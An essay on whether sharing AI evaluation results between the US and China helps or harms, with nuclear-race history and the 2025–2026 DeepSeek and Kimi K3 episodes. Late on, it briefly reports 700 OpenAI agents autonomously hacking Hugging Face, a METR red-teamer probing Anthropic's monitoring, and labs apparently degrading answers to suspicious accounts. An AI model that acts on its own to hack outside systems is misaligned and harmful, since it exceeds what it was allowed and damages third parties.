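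OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had already let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. An assessor who works inside the company can also see how it uses its models and which ones it has not offered for testing.

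By then, METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

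Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Removing the evidence protects Anthropic's methods, but a rival laboratory can still learn from the conclusions that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and that any lead it has may be growing.

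Embedded assessors have so far worked with American companies that invited them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement, whereas METR tested the American models in partnership with their developers. If that continues, outsiders will know much more about American internal models than Chinese ones. The Chinese government could read METR's published conclusions about American laboratories, but Washington would have nothing comparable about Chinese laboratories.

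### Four ways of sharing results

Two states that wanted to share results could choose how much to reveal. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What each side learns | What stays hidden | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| full scores | who is ahead and by how much | test methods and any models that a state holds back | haste in a close race, or a gamble by a hostile laggard |
| pass or fail against a threshold | which side of the threshold each state is on | the gap, while both are on the same side | false comfort just below the threshold |
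| results held by a trusted third party | answers to questions agreed in advance | the scores and the evidence | leaks, bias and mistakes that nobody else can check |
| safety findings without rankings | failures and remedies that the other side has found | most information about who is ahead | remedies that encourage a state to take more risk |

Full scores are the most useful for bargaining, including for working out whether the states could agree to share knowledge. If the states exchange them regularly, they can also see how fast each is progressing. But sharing full scores exposes them to the dangers of discovering that the race is close.

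Sharing only whether each side has passed a threshold does not always hide the gap between them. Suppose the leader scores 84 and the laggard 79. If the threshold is 90, neither passes, and neither can tell how far apart they are. If it is 80, only the leader passes, so both learn who is ahead. When the laggard passes two months later, they also learn roughly how long the lag was. If states used many thresholds, they would learn nearly as much as they would from full scores.

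A threshold can also hide how close a developer is to danger. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Laboratories at 1.97 and 1.1 would both be "below two", although their positions are very different.

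Evaluators may also disagree about who has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Two friendly organisations with access to much of the same data could tolerate that disagreement, but rival governments might each suspect the other of choosing the convenient answer. A threshold would work better if the two sides agreed beforehand on how to treat borderline results, perhaps by counting anything within the margin of error as a crossing.

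A trusted third party could hold the scores and answer only questions both states had approved, such as whether either has exceeded an agreed pace. There is a precedent among companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to non-public information, though none would have shown its competitors as much.

With only two racers, a third party would find it hard to keep each one's results secret from the other. If it publishes their average score, each can work out the other's from its own. If it announces that one unnamed state has crossed a threshold, the state that hasn't crossed it knows that the other has. Even announcing that the gap is suitable for a pact to share knowledge would reveal the gap if such a pact works only at a gap of two. The third party would have to choose questions whose answers are compatible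 with many different gaps.

The arrangement also requires someone both sides trust. An American non-profit might satisfy American companies but not the Chinese government, and each side could place spies in a jointly staffed body. Its staff would also know where the laboratories were vulnerable, and that information would be worth stealing. For example, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

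Better technology could reduce the need for trust. Bucknall and colleagues describe early work on testing environments that keep the test data private, and on audits whose results others can check. If rivals built such tools together, each might worry that the other had hidden a flaw that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The tools would help check whether a reported score was accurate, but they wouldn't show whether a state had submitted its best model. Somebody would still have to look inside the laboratories to find that out, with the dangers that Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons inspections.

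Safety findings without rankings avoid most of these problems, because states can share them without saying who is ahead. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. AI companies have made similar exchanges. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models, and quoted Anthropic as saying that such tests work better when organisations compare notes, since no single team can think of every useful scenario.

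Work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and improves both safety and capability. A leader might therefore refuse to share a safety technique for the same reason it would refuse to share any other advance.

Safer technology may also tempt states to use it sooner. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state ever deploys its most powerful version if each deployment has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both deploy it at every stage if the chance is below about 17%. A shared discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such results until they can reduce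 the risk much further. This problem is less likely among very hostile states, because they may already be deploying their most powerful technology, in which case making it safer reduces the danger they share.

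## What happened when rivals learned where they stood

In earlier technology races, governments sometimes learned how far ahead or behind they were from spies, satellites or a rival's public display. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several races from the nuclear age. With the German atomic bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap, the United States misjudged a rival and later learned more. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa's secrecy about its nuclear weapons prevented a race.

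### The German bomb

During the Second World War, American officials and scientists thought Germany was well ahead of them in atomic research, according to Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence. Their fear was reasonable, because the Germans had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, according to HistoryNet. The Germans had also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which was used in reactors, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it.

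According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that they probably could not build a bomb, and they never set up a large industrial programme. The Americans came to the opposite conclusion at about the same time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb had ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. In 1944 the Americans were spending 0.4% of national output on the project.

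General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, sent the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, learned from papers at Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research, according to his later account, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Germans had stopped expecting to build a bomb about two years earlier, but the Allies had continued to fear one.

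The Americans carried on after Goudsmit's discovery, tested a bomb eight months later and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. They were still at war with Japan, and they had already paid for most of the factories, so finishing the bomb cost little compared with what they had spent. If fear of Germany had been their only reason for building it, the discovery should have stopped or at least slowed them.

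Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the Manhattan Project as an example of neglected safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some of them worried until the test was over. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. That uncertainty can't explain the decision to go ahead with the test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, though it may explain choices made in the early years.

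Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. He was referring to the start of the project, before the government had committed itself, and news of a rival's weakness may have more effect at that stage. But this was one man's regret, and the government might have gone ahead without him.

By contrast, the Americans underestimated the Soviet Union. According to Houghton, they thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one almost four years earlier. Early in 1950 President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Americans sped up after learning that the Soviet Union was close, although they had not slowed down after learning that Germany was far behind.

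### Sputnik

Before October 1957, the American and Soviet governments each knew the other was working on a satellite. President Eisenhower saw no need to hurry, and the American project, Vanguard, had fallen behind schedule. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Eisenhower gave Vanguard a higher priority. A launch in December failed, but an American satellite reached orbit at the end of January, less than four months after Sputnik.

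The response went well beyond satellites. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents, Bird and Bird describe new science and engineering courses, financial help for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. They attribute these measures to both Sputnik and the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) six weeks earlier.

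Sputnik proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but it did not show how many they had or how well the rocket would work as a weapon. It was a poor weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. American intelligence agencies had to guess, and in November 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried.

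The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, found no solid evidence for the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. The agencies had previously predicted 500 long-range bombers. CIA analysts then studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers and found some ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was building planes in batches of five, not ten, and that the forecast was far too high. After Sputnik, the Air Force dropped the bomber forecast and, in effect, applied the same number to missiles. Sputnik had publicly demonstrated a real Soviet capability, which made the false missile estimate easier to believe.

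Emery-Xu and colleagues present Sputnik as a case of two states learning that they were close and starting to race. The two states did launch their satellites only a short time apart. But many American officials thought the United States was well behind, since it planned to have only 65 ICBMs by 1961, while the Soviet Union might have 500. Models in which a laggard takes risks therefore fit the officials' haste at least as well as models in which equals race.

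### The missile gap

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. The table compares an American intelligence estimate, approved a year later, with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force |
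|---|---|---|---|
| mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Air Force thought the Soviets had hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Individual officers may have thought so, but the Air Force's formal forecast for mid-1960 was only 35 launchers. The Air Force was also not alone in its mistake, since its mid-1961 forecast was within the range most agencies accepted.

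The agencies disagreed more about later years, and their forecasts tended to match their interests. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the director of the CIA predicted 400, and the Army and Navy predicted 200. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run and which would compete with the other services for money.

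The analysts had to prove that missiles did not exist. They calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they found no sign of either. But the U-2 spy planes had not photographed the whole country, so the missiles might have been somewhere else. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints.

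In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In June 1961 the main estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September the agencies had cut it to between 10 and 25 in the *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), published by the State Department. The Air Force disagreed, estimating about 50, so even much better evidence did not settle the argument.

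Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, had already concluded that the United States was ahead. He recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that this took him three or four weeks. His count included bombers as well as missiles, and he remembered the United States having about 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300.

### Why the Americans kept building

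The missile gap is a good test of whether learning the truth calms a race, because the United States had feared it was behind and then learned it was far ahead. In 1962, knowing this, McNamara recommended building 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) reported that all 1,000 launchers were in place, along with 656 on Polaris submarines.

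Emery-Xu and colleagues date the American force of more than 1,000 ICBMs to 1965, which is probably too early. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963) lists plans for 800 Minutemen by mid-1965 and 1,000 by mid-1967. For comparison, an estimate published by the State Department predicted 250 to 350 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1965.

McNamara attributed his decision to how long missiles took to build. An order placed in 1962 would produce a force five to seven years later, so he needed to know what the Soviets would have by then, not what they had already. In their September 1961 estimate, analysts correctly predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. But they declined to forecast further, saying only that the Soviets might be able to add 100 to 150 a year. If the Soviets had 100 launchers in mid-1963 and added 150 a year, they would have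 700 by mid-1967. McNamara chose to prepare for something like this, which he called the "most probable worst case".

Domestic politics also pushed the number up, and Congress kept pressing for more. McNamara remembered an Air Force commander telling President Kennedy that he expected to get 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The head of the Air Force asked for 3,000, while Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought perhaps 400 would be enough.

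McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, describes the dispute in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). He thought the Air Force was worried partly because the Navy was getting ahead of it with submarine missiles. When the secretary of labour visited missile sites to settle strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to take their case to Kennedy without telling McNamara. The Air Force was racing the Navy as well as the Soviet Union, and better information about Soviet missiles could not end its race with the Navy.

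By December 1963 Kermit Gordon, the president's budget director, doubted that the Minuteman missiles were necessary. The Pentagon wanted forces that could survive an attack and still kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Gordon pointed out that, under the conditions the Pentagon expected, the United States could do this in 1969 without any Minuteman missiles. Even under pessimistic conditions, the 950 already approved would nearly be enough. Yet he proposed only to delay some purchases. One argument against even this was that Congress and the public might not accept a budget with no further build-up.

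Better intelligence may still have limited the build-up. Kennedy and McNamara ordered a third of the missiles that the head of the Air Force wanted, and they would have found it much harder to order so few if they had still expected 640 Soviet launchers. Gordon also used the improved intelligence to argue for slowing down. The Americans kept building after they learned they were ahead, but there is no way to know how many missiles they would have built without that intelligence.

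### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. He said that after a surprise Soviet attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. According to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*, he added that Americans could see enough behind the Iron Curtain that they did not have to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

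Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. Gilpatric was telling him that Washington knew too, and that bluffing would no longer work. A newspaper column had leaked the new estimate a month earlier, but Gilpatric spoke with the president's approval. In the same speech, he announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and a larger production capacity for Minuteman, so he was not presenting American superiority as a reason to relax.

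Gilpatric later said that Kennedy's administration wanted the speech to show Moscow that it would resist any threat to West Berlin, and to encourage its European allies to rely less on nuclear weapons and more on conventional forces. In another interview with WGBH, he said the administration also wanted to avoid looking weak after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba that April.

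It is hard to show that Gilpatric's speech calmed the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which could have cut off Western access to the city. He dropped that deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech. Six days after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin checkpoint.

Some historians think the speech contributed to a worse crisis the following year, when Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Once he could no longer bluff, he had more reason to look for a quick way to close the gap. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States, and would not greatly increase its ICBM force until a new model was ready in late 1962. Khrushchev may have chosen Cuba because medium-range missiles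 could reach American cities from there.

But Khrushchev would have had much the same reason to put missiles in Cuba without Gilpatric's speech, because the Americans were ahead whether or not they said so. Air & Space Forces Magazine emphasises instead his belief, formed after the Bay of Pigs and a meeting in Vienna, that Kennedy was weak and would give way, which was a judgement about Kennedy's resolve rather than American strength. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* lists several causes, including a long history of US-Cuban conflict. It says the myth of the missile gap raised tensions and helped bring American missiles to Europe. On that account, the Americans' mistaken belief that they were behind did harm before Gilpatric corrected it.

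The speech may have pushed Khrushchev towards a gamble, but Gilpatric combined the information about the American lead with a threat and an announcement of more weapons. It is therefore unclear whether revealing a large lead is dangerous in itself. A quieter disclosure, with an offer to limit missiles on both sides, might have had a different effect.

### South Africa's secret weapons

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons from 1971 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. All six were fission devices, which get their energy from splitting atoms, as the bombs dropped on Japan did. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly call the first one thermonuclear, a type that uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful.

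Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race. South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were, so they did not try to catch up, and other countries responded only moderately because they did not realise how much South Africa had achieved. However, this is not a useful example of secrecy preventing a race, because those rivals were unlikely to race anyway.

It is difficult to name a rival that would have raced South Africa had it known about the bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a handful of South African ones would not have left them behind. Hostile neighbours such as Angola and Mozambique were poor and had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. Secrecy more plausibly protected South Africa from sanctions or an attack, both of which Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention.

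South Africa's nuclear programme was also only partly secret. The United States had stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa because the country refused inspections. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected what appeared to be a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviets told the Americans, and international pressure led South Africa to abandon its preparations there. Outsiders who learned something about the programme tried to stop it and did not start programmes of their own.

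### Fitting models to history

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a case of hidden information between states that were far apart in capability, and Sputnik as a case of public information between states that were close. Yet the two cases involve the same governments in the same years, and even the same rocket, since the first Soviet ICBM also launched the Soviet satellites. The Americans hurried in both. Because the cases overlap so much, how well the history fits the model depends largely on how each case is labelled.

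They also say that the Soviet Union built missiles slowly because it knew it was ahead. The Soviets did test an ICBM first, but the United States began to deploy its own in 1959 and had more by 1961, perhaps earlier. American analysts had a simpler explanation for the slow start, which was that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the clumsy first missiles and concentrate on a better one.

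Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, which are easy to find once the outcome is known. A fairer test would first list every occasion on which a government sharply revised its view of a rival, including those after which it changed nothing, and only then look at what happened next. It would also compare these occasions with periods without such a revision, because governments build weapons then too.

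We might still learn little about safety from such a test. The race models predict how many precautions a racer will abandon, whereas the records of these episodes mostly cover missile numbers, spending and dates. The number of missiles a government builds doesn't show how carefully it built them. National prestige also explains much of the response to Sputnik, but the models include it only as one of many possible reasons for not wanting a rival to win.

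The clearest accident happened in October 1960, when one of the new Soviet ICBMs exploded at its launch site before its first test flight. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. The CIA later heard from its agents that the explosion had killed or injured hundreds of officials and staff. The Soviets knew how few missiles they had and badly needed this one to work, so the disaster could be an example of a country that was behind taking risks to catch up. But the CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint attributes the explosion to a malfunction and doesn't mention haste, and new Soviet and American rockets often exploded in those years.

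## What the United States and China learned about each other in 2025 and 2026

American and Chinese developers reveal far more about their AI than the Soviet Union did about its missiles. They publish test scores and sell access to their deployed models. Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights, so the American government can download them and test them itself. The record of 2025 and 2026 is therefore only a partial test of transparency. It can show how governments and companies reacted when a rival's new model surprised them, but not what two secretive states would do if they suddenly opened up.

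### How far behind China is

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compares Chinese models with American ones. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI fits a score for each model to the test results, on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a question that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of answering correctly. CAISI put the lag at eight months because DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 seemed only two months behind.

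The choice of questions matters even more when the gap is expressed as a percentage. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by 99% to 96% on one mathematics contest, but by 78% to 44% on a private test of translating code between programming languages. When both models can answer nearly every question, their scores will be close even if one model is much more capable.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap between the United States and China at 9% in May 2026 and a record-low 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released another model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in April, Caixin Global (2026) had already reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. The fall in Bloomberg's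 measure is some evidence that China was catching up, but percentages from different indices can't be compared.

A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it also depends on the method. scaling01 describes three ways to calculate it. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and the laggard releases one that scores 105 in December. The lag is 11 months if we count from the leader's January model, the last one that the laggard's model beats. It is five months if we count from the July model, the first one that beats the laggard's. If we draw a straight line between the leader's two scores, the leader passed 105 in April, and the lag is eight months.

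The scores are also uncertain. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored almost the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. But the uncertainty range for DeepSeek's score extends from about the level of a model released in January to nearly that of one released in July, so the lag could have been anywhere from five to ten months.

People who follow the race closely also disagree. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder blames a shortage of computing power, not a lack of talent. China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin, head of an AI research institute at Tsinghua University. *On Kimi K3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, assesses the model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes how the gap looked from Washington a few days after that release.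 *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays the news site The Information's account of discussions inside DeepSeek.

| Published | Whose estimate | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| July 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder | 6 to 18 months |
| July 2026 | Mowshowitz, for Kimi K3 | at least 4 months, probably about 6 |
| July 2026 | Chow, on the view from Washington | weeks |
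| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin | 2 to 3 months |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek researchers | 3 to 6 months, or 9 if they can no longer learn from American models' answers |

The nine-month figure is a forecast, not a measurement. It concerns how far Chinese models might fall behind if American companies succeed in cutting Chinese ones off, so it doesn't contradict the record lows. Some of that condition disappeared as the story spread. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) states in its headline that Chinese models may fall behind "by up to nine months". The researchers' estimate of the current lag matches DeepSeek's public description of V4 as three to six months behind, which suggests that the company was not understating V4's capabilities.

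Some of these estimates come from people with an interest in the answer, as the American armed services had in their missile forecasts. NIST, which runs CAISI, calls the centre a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to a set of tests before it saw the results, which limited its ability to favour American models.

Both countries can therefore read the same scores and still not know how far apart they are. Estimates of the gap in July 2026 ranged from weeks to 18 months. The situation is closer to the private-information case than the amount of published data suggests, especially since nearly all of the data describe deployed models.

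### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It was cheaper than similar American models, and many investors had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to matching them. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would bring forward some releases.

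Much of what followed was not a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced the model in December, with a launch planned for around the end of January. Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, became public the day after R1 came out and several days before the shares fell, so its backers must have prepared it earlier.

In February, Alibaba announced new investments in China that Brookings puts at more than $53 billion over three years. DeepSeek's success may have encouraged the investments, but Alibaba also sells computing power, so it had commercial reasons to build data centres.

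The American government began to measure Chinese AI more systematically. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. CAISI published a study of DeepSeek's models that autumn. In November, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones.

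By the end of 2025, the United States was loosening its controls on AI chip exports to China, even though its lead had shrunk. It had first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, when some experts thought it was at least three years ahead. In April 2025 it also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision within months, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China by April 2026, because Beijing had blocked the purchases. Nvidia's interest in selling chips, the wider trade dispute and China's wish to build its own chips all affected what happened, and any of them may have mattered more than the size of the gap.

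In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

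This resembles the race to the bottom in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although OpenAI's exception depends on a rival's carelessness, not on how close the rival is. OpenAI did not present the revision as a response to DeepSeek. The revised rule permits weaker safeguards, but that is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened them.

### After Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. It quoted an analyst who expected the news to "trigger some code red". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind.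 He was less certain when he spoke to Chow, saying he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

Other observers thought Kimi K3's scores overstated its abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere. A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

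Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, posted that the results showed Kimi K3 was still behind America's leading models. This correction took seven days because Moonshot let outsiders use the model, whereas American intelligence took almost four years after Sputnik to correct its exaggerated forecasts of Soviet missiles. However, the institutes tested only hacking and called their results preliminary. The Decoder reports that the British institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The hacking results are consistent with a gap that was narrowing but had not closed.

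American companies soon released stronger models. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios reported the day after Kimi K3's release that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so Kimi K3 did not cause this progress. At most, Moonshot's success could have persuaded the two companies to finish sooner.

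The American campaign against distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, had also begun before July. Fudan CGAIG's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a Chinese university, dates a White House memorandum on the subject to April. The paper puts "intellectual property theft" in quotation marks and describes distillation as a widely accepted technique. On 8 September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless.

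Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively that month, Parekh reports. Chinese researchers believe that the companies' newest models now give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. If so, a measure intended to protect the American lead may also hide part of it from China, because a Chinese laboratory that tests an American model through such an account will underestimate the model. American evaluators do not have this problem with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, which they can run on their own computers.

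A chip rule from November is more likely to be a response to Kimi K3. The Commerce Department now requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot had obtained most of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and Parekh writes that this was vital for training the model. But Anthropic has also argued that Chinese laboratories stay close by exploiting loopholes in export controls, and a crackdown on smuggling a year earlier had pushed Chinese companies towards renting. Washington might therefore have imposed the rule even if Kimi K3 had been a poor model.

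### Whether closeness led to haste

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostile racers who learn they are close take fewer precautions. The public record can't show whether this happened, because most of the evidence would be inside the companies. If a laboratory had cut its pre-release testing from eight weeks to four because of Kimi K3, outsiders might never have known.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the institutes told it to. Nobody outside Moonshot can say whether the company would have added stronger safeguards in a slower race, so it is unclear whether this is an example of a laggard neglecting safety to catch up. The test results also do not show which country's developers were more careful, because the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

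American executives became more cautious in public, and by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both talking about slowing down. Kimi K3 had come as a surprise in July, but so had an attack in which 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The attack was evidence that AI is dangerous, which is a reason for more care even in a close race, so we can't tell from the executives' statements how they would have reacted to Kimi K3 alone.

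The record more clearly fits the predictions about how racers fight over a capability gap. Chinese companies smuggled chips and, by the American account, copied American models, much as players did in the simulation games. The United States restricted their access and withheld more from them. Its use of licences and account bans resembles a mild, non-military form of preventive attack.

A few people on the Chinese side may also be giving up, as laggards do in models of patent races. Parekh reports that one researcher at a leading Chinese company said he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. But they had lost access to chips, so this doesn't show that learning of a large gap would have had the same effect.

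### Talks about incidents, not scores

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two countries had not held official talks on the subject for two years. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, which raised concern in both capitals. This display of strength may have helped bring the two sides together. But some Chinese experts already wanted to talk. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called in January for official dialogue to resume, according to AI Safety China, a newsletter that follows the Chinese debate.

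In May an American official described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" while explaining the plan for talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He wanted the two governments to agree on practices that would keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 made the American lead look much smaller, but the talks still went ahead, which suggests that feeling safely ahead was not the Americans' only reason for talking.

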